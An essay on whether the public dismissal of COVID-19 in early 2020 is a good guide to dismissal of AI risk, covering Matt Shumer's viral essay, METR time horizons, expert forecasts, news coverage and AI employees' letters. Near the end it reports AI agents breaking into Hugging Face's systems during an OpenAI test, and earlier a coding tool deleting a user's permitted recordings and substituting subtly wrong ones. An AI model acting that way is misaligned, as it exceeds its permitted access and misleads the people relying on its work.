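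Shah therefore saw no strong reason to expect the institutions that failed in 2020 to fail in the same way over AI. Raemon answered that another regulator could easily have the same habits as the one that delayed testing, and that internal politics might cause similar failures at technology companies. Shah also said that people who predict the future from past failures should count the successes too. Humanity had kept deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they could have been, and the same reasoning suggests that it would avoid the worst from AI. Shah did not find this argument convincing himself, but it is a fair reply to anyone who treats the pandemic as proof of general incompetence.

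Matthew Barnett thought Krakovna had compared the pandemic with the wrong scenario. He thought it was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly in a world that had been paying it no attention. In a slow takeoff, AI would be doing a lot of valuable work long before it became dangerous, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. In early 2020, by contrast, people had to analyze data carefully to tell that the virus was worse than flu.

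Another commenter replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had already given governments repeated warnings. Krakovna partly agreed with Barnett. She thought the response after January 2020 was closer to a takeoff lasting months, while the lack of preparation in earlier years better matched a slow one. But she doubted that visible effects of AI would produce agreement about the risk. She thought that if every home had a capable robot, some people would worry more about general AI, and others would point out that their robot had never tried to take over the world.

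A later essay, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, drew on the whole course of the pandemic and reached a calmer conclusion. It argued that crises usually end near the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so people predicting the effects of AI should mostly ignore the best and worst cases. A commenter objected that this only helps if one already knows the range. If there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies, the middle outcome is tolerable, but if the chance is 97 per cent, the middle outcome is that everyone dies. We can't learn from the course of a pandemic which probability is closer to the truth about AI.

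### Shumer's essay

The comparison reached a far larger audience on 10 February 2026, when Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing tool, posted an essay on X. Fortune published a shortened version the next day. In that version, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, about three weeks before everything changed. He thought people were now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

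In QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), the journalist Benjamin Hart reported that the essay had 73 million views by the morning of 12 February, but warned that X's figures are not always reliable. Six days later, Advisor Perspectives (2026) put the total above 80 million. Far fewer people will have read it. The technology writer Om Malik admitted in om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) that he had started and stopped reading it a dozen times.

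Shumer's main claim was about jobs. He wrote that he no longer did the technical work of his job, because he could describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and come back to a finished product. He expected lawyers, accountants, doctors and others to have the same experience within one to five years, and thought that no work done on a computer was safe in the medium term. He cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within the same one to five years. He advised readers to use AI for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about taking on debt.

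Nothing in the Fortune version is about AI killing people or escaping human control, although "much, much bigger than Covid" sounds like a claim about deaths. In *Fact checking AI claims*, the communications director Nicolle Weeks quotes Shumer as also predicting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better ones. That prediction is about the speed of progress, which could make either job losses or a catastrophe more likely. But the two are separate, because millions of people could lose their jobs to AI systems that work exactly as intended, while the disasters that worry safety researchers mostly involve systems that do something nobody intended, or people who misuse them. Whether Shumer is right about jobs therefore won't show whether a catastrophe is coming.

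Later that month the finance newsletter Citrini warned of an "economic pandemic" in which AI would enrich the owners of computing power while ordinary consumers saw none of the gains. Fortune (2026) reports that this memo also alarmed investors, and that the trading firm Citadel Securities rejected it, partly because software jobs were increasing. Citrini's metaphor for economic damage has no bearing on whether people were wrong to be calm.

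### Thin evidence and commercial interest

Shumer supported his claims mostly with his own experience and conversations with a few lawyers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype" and complained that it gave no data on how often AI-written software contains errors. He thought Shumer should have mentioned that when METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports the length of task a model can complete, it means the model succeeds half the time. He also thought Shumer should have mentioned another METR study, in which some programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

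Marcus also contrasted Shumer's experience with that of Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had taken the virus seriously early on. She reported that Anthropic's programming tool was sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted recordings of English speech sounds that she had obtained permission to use and replaced them with subtly wrong ones of its own. But Marcus agreed with Shumer that programmers could now leave the newest systems to work alone for longer.

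Other critics doubted that progress in programming would carry over to other jobs. Malik reports that Jeremy Kahn of Fortune accused Shumer of fear-mongering. According to *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, a summary of the objections, most other work has no equivalent of the automatic tests that tell a programmer whether code runs correctly. Even human experts who graded answers on a benchmark of professional tasks agreed only about 71 per cent of the time. An AI system has an advantage when it can check its own work, so success at programming is weak evidence of how well AI will do in law or medicine.

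In February 2020, Piper could point to official case counts that readers could check again the next day, whereas Shumer's readers mostly had to take his word for it. That makes his essay a weak reason to believe its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true and better evidence about AI did exist.

His critics also questioned his motives. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes Jeffrey Bilbro, an editor at Front Porch Republic, who said that Shumer had "a vested interest in spreading AI hype". In 2024 Shumer had promoted his own model as the world's best open-source model, but independent researchers could not reproduce the results. By Malik's account, he apologised for having "got ahead of himself". That episode is a good reason to want independent confirmation of what he reports about his own work. Malik added that the critics were also selling something, whether a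 book, a newsletter or a reputation.

Someone who sells AI tools benefits when people believe that AI will soon be indispensable at work, but benefits much less when they believe that it might get out of control. Shumer's commercial interests are therefore a better reason to distrust his claims about jobs than to distrust other people's warnings of catastrophe.

### Gradual and uneven effects

The day after Shumer posted his essay, John Coogan published *AI Is Not Covid*, in which he objected that infections can't keep growing exponentially because a virus runs out of people to infect. They follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. He expected AI to affect society through a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. He also thought the effects would be uneven. Anyone could catch the virus, but patients would still want a human surgeon to operate on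 them, and parents would not leave their children in the care of a robot.

Coogan is right about the shape of the curve, but in the early stages the difference is too small to notice. Take the invented country from the earlier example, where 100 people have caught a virus and the total doubles every five days. If no more than 10 million people can ever catch it, the number infected after *t* days is:

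10,000,000 / (1 + 99,999 × 2^(−*t*/5))

With limited growth, there are about 393,000 infections on day 60, against 410,000 with unlimited growth. By day 90 the figures are 7.2 million and 26 million. So the limit has a large effect on how the epidemic ends, but someone who dismissed the virus on day 30 because growth must eventually stop would still have been badly wrong. Similarly, knowing that AI progress will level off at some point is reassuring only if it does so before the systems become dangerous.

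Other critics made the better objection that companies adopt technology slowly. Weeks noted that electricity took about 50 years to transform manufacturing, and cited a survey in which 56 per cent of companies investing in AI saw no return. The blogger Pedro Pavón wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that COVID-19 was "indifferent to human institutions", while AI has to pass through markets, regulation and purchasing departments. Institutions did affect how far the virus spread, as Taiwan and South Korea showed. But Pavón was right that AI is different, because an office only starts using it if somebody decides to, while a virus spreads when people do nothing.

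This weakens Shumer's prediction about jobs much more than it weakens warnings of catastrophe. AI can't replace most office workers until most firms adopt it, but a single developer's system could conceivably do great harm while most firms are still running pilot projects.

### Fear and lost opportunity

Nine days after Shumer's article appeared in Fortune, the magazine published a reply by two researchers with posts at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could complete complex work very quickly. They objected that opening with a pandemic that had killed millions was bound to frighten people, whatever Shumer intended. He had since said that he did not mean to scare anyone. They thought frightened people would miss opportunities and press legislators to restrict AI. They preferred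 tax credits for training and laws protecting people's right to use AI. One of their examples was a father who had used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and find experts who could help.

Chilson and Frazier were a little unfair to Shumer, who spent much of his article urging people to use AI and told them that their dreams had just got closer. Like Farhad Manjoo in his column on pandemic panic, they also did not try to estimate how large the danger was. Fear of AI may well do the harm they describe, but whether that harm is worth accepting depends on the size of the danger.

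### The argument as premises and a conclusion

In September 2026, the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman used the comparison to warn of an AI catastrophe in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*. He began with one of President Trump's reassuring remarks from February 2020. He blamed a "failure of imagination" for both COVID-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and said that AI now fully engaged his own imagination. He wanted the American and Chinese governments to work together to defend power grids and water systems, and would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real danger.

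That preference is reasonable if the danger is likely enough, but imagining a disaster does not make it more likely. People in 2020 did not quite lack imagination either, since specialists had predicted a pandemic for years and Britain had a written plan for one.

In its simplest form, the popular argument goes like this:

1. In early 2020, many respected people dismissed the danger from a new virus.
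2. The danger was real.
3. Many respected people now dismiss the danger from AI.
4. Therefore the danger from AI is real.

The first two premises are true. Even if the third is too, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people also dismiss dangers that turn out to be minor. People who dismissed the American swine flu scare of 1976, for example, were right. The argument would also need the premise that dangers dismissed by respected people are usually real, and one pandemic can't establish that.

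Suppose one alarm in ten is about a real danger, and respected people dismiss 90 per cent of the false alarms. The chance that a dismissed alarm is about a real danger then depends on how often they dismiss true alarms.

| Share of real dangers that people dismiss | Chance that a dismissed danger is real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the first row, people are good at telling real dangers from false ones, so their dismissal lowers the chance that a danger is real from 10 per cent to 1. In the last row, they dismiss real and false dangers equally often, so the chance stays at 10 per cent. COVID-19 is a reason to move down the table, at least for a reader who had assumed that experts and journalists would nearly always recognise a serious threat. But it is only one case, and people cite it because dismissal turned out so badly, so it shouldn't move anyone very far.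 Dismissal would raise the chance above 10 per cent only if people dismissed real dangers more often than false ones, and nothing about early 2020 suggests that they do.

Weeks complained that Shumer's comparison makes scepticism feel like "dangerous denial". Shumer's phrase "the 'this seems overblown' phase" does suggest that a reader's doubts are a sign of what is coming. But people react the same way to false alarms, so they need evidence about AI itself to tell whether a disaster is coming.

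Arguments that use the pandemic against concern about AI have the same weakness, because even if governments overreacted to COVID-19, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. For example, in September 2026 The Patriot Post, a conservative American site, published *AI Panic and COVID*, whose subheading called for "a pause on the AI panic".

Roger Bate made a more careful version of this case in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* in January 2026. He thought governments had responded to the pandemic with extreme measures based on worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes. He doubted that the same institutions could be trusted to oversee AI. Bate and Krakovna both concluded from the pandemic that institutions handle uncertainty badly, but Krakovna feared they would act too late on AI, while Bate feared they would go too far. Both could be right,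 since Britain locked down late and some American schools stayed closed for a year, but neither argument can show how dangerous AI is.

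## Whether dismissal of AI risk follows the same pattern

The comparison with 2020 could still be useful if people dismiss AI risk for the same reasons they dismissed the virus. Readers who knew that journalists were again treating the latest figures as a forecast, or that worried experts were again keeping quiet, would have reason to discount their reassurance. Readers can look for these habits without first settling how dangerous AI is.

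### Claims that progress had stalled

In August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects some of the headlines. New Scientist said its "modest gains" suggested a slowdown, the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". On 11 August, The Conversation's *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* (2025) suggested that the age of ever more complicated models might be ending. A week later, Advisor Perspectives' *Is AI Winter Upon Us?* (2025) said that if GPT-5 was a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, it was "a tiny one indeed".

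Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, argues that critics of GPT-5 compared the wrong things. GPT-4 amazed people because they knew only much older systems, but they compared GPT-5 with rival models that were a few months old. Frequent releases make each step look small. If a capability doubles every seven months and a better model comes out every two months, each model improves on the last by only 22 per cent. At that rate, the total gain over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is almost eighteenfold.

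Some of the evidence for a slowdown also came from tests on which models already scored close to the maximum. The New Scientist reporter told Obsolete that GPT-3 had scored 44 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and GPT-4 had scored 86, while GPT-5 added only a few points. But no model could have repeated that 42-point gain, because only 14 points were left. The shortage of American test kits in February 2020 had similarly hidden the growth in COVID-19 infections.

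METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is less vulnerable to this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks and tested models on the same ones. The table gives the METR estimates that Obsolete cites and the doubling times they imply.

| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
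|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 6.1 months |

By these figures, the horizon doubled a little faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It grew about 33-fold in the first interval and about 27-fold in the second, which Obsolete interprets as a possible slight slowdown, but the second interval was five months shorter.

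Results from later models are also evidence against a stall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a result that METR published in May 2026 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos could complete tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes with 80 per cent reliability, whereas GPT-5 had managed tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes with only 50 per cent reliability.

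The claims of a stall were therefore wrong, at least about software. The journalists who compared the virus with flu mostly ignored growth, whereas the critics of GPT-5 considered it and concluded that it was ending. It was reasonable to look for a slowdown, since technologies do level off, but the critics were wrong to infer one from a single disappointing launch and from tests that could no longer register much improvement. Others had made a similar mistake before. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) notes that in the early 2020s a few commentators thought AI had lost momentum, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

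METR's figures have limits too. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, and that AI systems' abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. The longest of those tasks takes a person 16 hours, so the set can't measure time horizons much longer than that. Obsolete also cites a METR experiment in which AI-written code that passed automatic tests still needed a lot of work to be usable. But the estimates seem fairly stable. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

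### Why growing capability is not growing harm

In 2020 a rise in infections led to a rise in deaths about three weeks later, in a proportion that scientists could estimate. Nobody knows of a comparable ratio between a model's time horizon and the harm it will do.

Suppose that a certain kind of serious misuse requires an AI system to do a month of skilled work, or 160 hours, without help. GPT-5's horizon was about 2.3 hours, so the number of doublings needed is:

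log₂(160 / 2.3) ≈ 6.1

If the horizon doubles every seven months, models will reach 160 hours in early 2029. If it doubles every four months, as METR thought it might have in 2024, they will reach it in the second half of 2027. Until then, this kind of misuse will do no harm, even if capability is growing fast. Several years without harm would therefore be weak evidence of safety, just as a low death toll was in February 2020.

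But harm might not begin when models reach the threshold, either. Someone would have to attempt the misuse and get past the developer's safeguards, and the intended victims might have equally capable systems to defend themselves. The 160-hour figure is also invented, and nobody knows the real one. Extrapolating from the time horizon allows a fair guess about what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two, but a separate argument is needed to show that anyone will come to harm.

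### Experts who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and superforecasters for numerical predictions about AI. In its late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An earlier study by the institute had found the same for three other tests.

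The error looks smaller in light of a reader's comment below that report. The hard section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them, so it added only two to the total. An expert who predicted 14 per cent expected about two correct answers instead of five, which is a large error in percentage terms but a difference of only about three problems.

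The next example depends less on a few problems. In April and May 2026 the institute asked how long METR's 80 per cent horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, but Mythos reached 3.1 before the survey closed. Asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts may have good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, but they may also be underestimating exponential growth, as disease modellers did when their early forecasts of American cases were too low by about half.

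Underestimating the speed of progress is different from dismissing the risk, though, and this panel did not dismiss it. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, which is too high to call "trivial", the word William Schaffner used for the risk from the virus.

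Many experts also think that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Beyond Fire Alarms* (Grace, 2021) cites a large survey of machine-learning researchers that Grace ran with colleagues. The median respondent saw about a 5 per cent chance that very advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A journalist can easily find an expert who says that AI is harmless, but that expert would not be typical of those surveyed.

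The panel's forecasts are reassuring mainly when compared with the AI companies' claims. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI laboratory leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The experts are also more optimistic than the public about AI's effects. In the spring survey, 57.5 per cent expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Between summer 2025 and the following spring, both the experts and the superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI would matter, but most individuals changed their answers only slightly.

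### A scenario that ran too fast

People who expected rapid AI progress have made the opposite error, overestimating its pace. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems go from automating programming to far surpassing human abilities during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the scenario with what happened, and finds that progress on the predicted quantities was about 65 per cent as fast as forecast overall.

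One of the worst predictions was about SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults. The scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The group also concluded that AI was speeding up AI research less than it had thought. However, OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

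At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, events that take a month in the scenario take about a month and a half in reality. The group calculates that the transition it had set in 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if spending on computing power grows more slowly. That delay would matter a great deal to anyone preparing for the transition, but it would not make the transition safe. A scenario that is roughly right about its first nine months can still be completely wrong about how it ends.

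Other forecasters did not consistently underestimate progress either. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey about 2025 were about right on tests of capability, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecaster who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence found that her predictions for that year were somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue. In early 2020, by contrast, the modellers and the superforecasters mostly erred in the same direction. A reader therefore can't assume that AI is progressing faster than experts say.

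### Do news outlets dismiss AI together?

If a complacency cascade had formed around AI, most news coverage of it would be reassuring and similar across outlets. Research on the coverage has not found either pattern.

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares news articles from several regions and finds that North American ones emphasise caution more than innovation or collaboration. Vicsek and her colleagues found a similarly cautious tone in 208 articles about AI that appeared in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Those articles also focused more on everyday uses than on speculation about the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023, which found that reporters were more critical than people had assumed.

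Other research has found the opposite. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage focused on economics and gave "largely positive evaluations" of AI. In Denmark, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47 per cent of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive and 32 per cent as neutral. These results are compatible, since articles about businesses adopting AI are likely to be more positive than articles about AI in general, and coverage differs between countries and years.

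None of these measures closely matches the dismissal of COVID-19 in early 2020. A cautious article may be about biased hiring software and ignore catastrophe. An enthusiastic one may exaggerate what AI can do, the opposite of calling it hype, and still leave readers unworried. Some writers treat catastrophe as a distraction. The Reuters Institute article, which argues for more critical reporting on AI, refers to "wild claims about possible future existential risk". That is closer to the flu comparison, in which journalists compared a danger people could already see with one they could not.

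Coverage also varies too much to look like a single cascade. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that outlets in six countries prioritised different AI risks. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets within the United States also differed in the risks they prioritised, and used politicised language about them. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles and found that how often they described AI as if it had a mind depended more on the outlet than on the region. No known study tests whether news outlets imitate each other on AI, so this part of the comparison lacks direct evidence.

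There is a little evidence that outlets rely on the same experts. After the New Yorker interviewed Gary Marcus about GPT-5, Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* drew heavily on his remarks and presented them as what many people were coming to suspect. A reader of both articles would have learned the opinion of one well-known sceptic, who had been criticising OpenAI for years. Schaffner's "blip" remark had spread from outlet to outlet in the same way.

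The Financial Times shortened a quotation much as headline writers had dropped "for now" in January 2020. According to Obsolete, the newspaper's article on whether AI was hitting a wall quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as saying that it made sense for people to focus on useful applications. The article left out his next point, that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". The newspaper restored the words after he complained. Obsolete suspects that the newspaper had chosen its story in advance, but one shortened quotation isn't enough to show that.

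Some officials welcomed the idea of a stall in AI progress. Two days after GPT-5 launched, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". A disappointing product does not seem to prove this, since most people who warn of catastrophe worry about later systems.

### The room full of smoke

Grace's essay is about whether people hide their worries about AI because they don't want to look frightened. She was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI. In his view, a fire alarm gets people out of a building mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He thought no future advance in AI would do the same, so people waiting for one would wait until it was too late.

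Yudkowsky relied on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room, then piped in what looked like smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 per cent did. When all three people were real participants, five of the eight groups never reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

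If the three students had each acted as they would have alone, the chance that none of them reported it would have been:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.016

On that basis, about 98 per cent of groups should have raised the alarm, but only three of the eight did. Although eight groups is a small sample, the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear why they kept quiet. Yudkowsky thinks that each student tried to look calm while watching the others, and mistook their composure for a sign of safety. But the students who had stayed told the researchers that they hadn't thought there was a fire. They had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all of them claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, participants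 who heard someone having a seizure were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too. Nobody could see how they reacted, so embarrassment is a poor explanation for the delay.

Grace calls the idea that shame about fear makes people less cautious the "fear shame" hypothesis. She finds it plausible because she felt embarrassed wearing a heavy respirator during the pandemic when nobody else had one. But she thinks it would also be hard to wear a cape in public, or to get up and leave a group if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. Neither would make her look frightened, so she suspects that people mostly dislike standing out. She also points out that a group may be right to be calmer than a person alone, since it can combine several people's judgement. The experiment makes groups look foolish partly because the researchers designed the smoke to seem dangerous.

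She also disagrees with Yudkowsky about alarms, arguing that people often ignore real ones and that societies have acted on threats such as the hole in the ozone layer without any single event that made concern respectable. In her account, somebody mentions a worry casually, others respond, and the concern grows or fades as people learn more. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Once a few people have spoken up, others can join them with little risk of embarrassment, and expressing the worry may even become a way to show loyalty to one political side. She recommends making it easier to speak early, for example by discussing a risk in small groups or publishing surveys that a nervous person can cite.

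### From thirteen signatures to more than a thousand

AI company employees' own account suggests that confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle for them than embarrassment. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. The letter said that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The Hill reported that six of the signers stayed anonymous. Someone who fears a lawsuit or the loss of a job has a different problem from a student who doesn't want to look silly, although either may keep quiet.

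On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a very different letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter launched with 1,134 signatures. The blogger Zvi counted 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

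This is strong evidence that many people in the industry can now express concern in public. No group of comparable size and seniority warned about the virus in January 2020. But the letter doesn't show that the fear of speaking out has gone. Its signatories ask for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, which is a milder request than an immediate halt. An employee whose chief executive has signed also risks little by signing, and more than a thousand people share the blame if the letter turns out to be mistaken. The reputational model predicts that people will speak more freely in those conditions. It is much riskier for someone to say that their own employer should stop work today.

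The letter also shows how much the people warning about AI differ from those who warned about COVID-19 in 2020, such as Daniel Lucey and Amesh Adalja. Many of those warning about AI now also build and sell it. Sceptics suspect that they talk about danger to advertise their products, because a product that might change the world sounds worth buying. Companies may also hope for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

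Vicsek and her colleagues, by contrast, found that coverage was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. In those articles, which predate ChatGPT, companies seem to have promoted their products by praising them. Publicly asking for ways to slow down is also an odd sales strategy for firms competing so closely. Still, the companies' commercial motive is a reason to look for evidence from outsiders, such as the academics and forecasters on the institute's panel.

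### No case count and no deadline

In February 2020 people could disagree about what the case numbers meant, but nearly everyone used the same numbers. AI progress has no equivalent shared measure. Someone arguing that progress is rapid can cite METR's time horizon or OpenAI's revenue, while someone arguing that it is slow can cite SWE-bench Verified.

A single forecast can get different scores depending on how it is measured. The AI Futures Project's figure of 65 per cent is an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions is 75 per cent, but seven of those 15 predictions concern computing power, and the group thinks this gives the subject too much weight. On METR's 80 per cent horizon, progress was 66 per cent as fast as in the AI Futures Project's original graph, which contained an error, and 104 per cent as fast as in a central version of its model.

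Counting incidents would not solve the problem. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that many of the sources in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, are newspaper articles. The count may therefore rise if journalists write more about AI, even if AI systems are doing no more harm. Confirmed COVID-19 cases also depended on how much testing was done, but laboratories could correct for that by testing more widely.

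The other difference is how long it takes to learn who was right. Anyone who said in late January 2020 that the virus would be a blip was clearly wrong by the end of March. The median expert on the institute's panel doesn't expect AGI until 2050, so some of today's commentators will have retired before anyone can say whether they were right. This delay weakens the penalty for both false alarms and false reassurance, since a person who warns of disaster can keep saying that it hasn't happened yet, and a person who dismisses the risk can't be proven wrong until it does. Groups that publish dated predictions and grade themselves, as the AI Futures Project did, give the public something to check in the meantime.

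### AI alarms that failed

Sceptics can point to earlier predictions about AI that did not come true. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton later became one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so his critics have an obvious reason to cite the forecast.

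In his long 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted very rapid AI progress. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks one of his claims as wrong. He had expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, but the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. The scorecard leaves open his central prediction, that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

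AI research has gone through periods of excitement, which researchers call AI summers, followed by periods of disappointment, which they call AI winters. Grace observes that people who discuss AI now are "falling over themselves" to keep their distance from the over-optimistic predictors of the past. Doctors who remembered the swine flu scare of 1976 had a similar reason for caution.

These failures are a better guide to forecasts about jobs and timing than to forecasts of catastrophe. Hinton was wrong about how soon a profession would disappear, not about a disaster. Most warnings that AI might kill very large numbers of people give no date, or one that is still in the future, so they have not yet proved right or wrong. By contrast, most of the epidemics that people remembered in 2020 had ended, though they were a small and mixed sample.

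### The incidents of July 2026

Italy's outbreak changed news coverage of COVID-19. The nearest AI equivalent came in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test.

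This was relevant new evidence for people who had thought of loss of control as a speculative worry, since the agents had attacked a real company. Unlike the break-in, though, the outbreak in Lombardy was certain to produce more cases within days, so journalists had a bigger story every morning. A break-in by AI agents may lead to others, but the first one doesn't determine how many or how soon.

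"Pacing the Frontier" appeared eight days after OpenAI's discovery, but it may not have been a response to it. A statement with more than a thousand signatures from competing companies probably took longer than that to organise, and its request concerned the automation of AI research, which had worried many of the signatories for years. To find out whether the incidents changed the coverage, researchers would need to compare the tone and number of articles before and after July, much as Blanc and colleagues counted articles on the virus in Le Monde. A change might be harder to detect than in 2020 if American coverage was already as cautious as *The Many Morals of AI* suggests.
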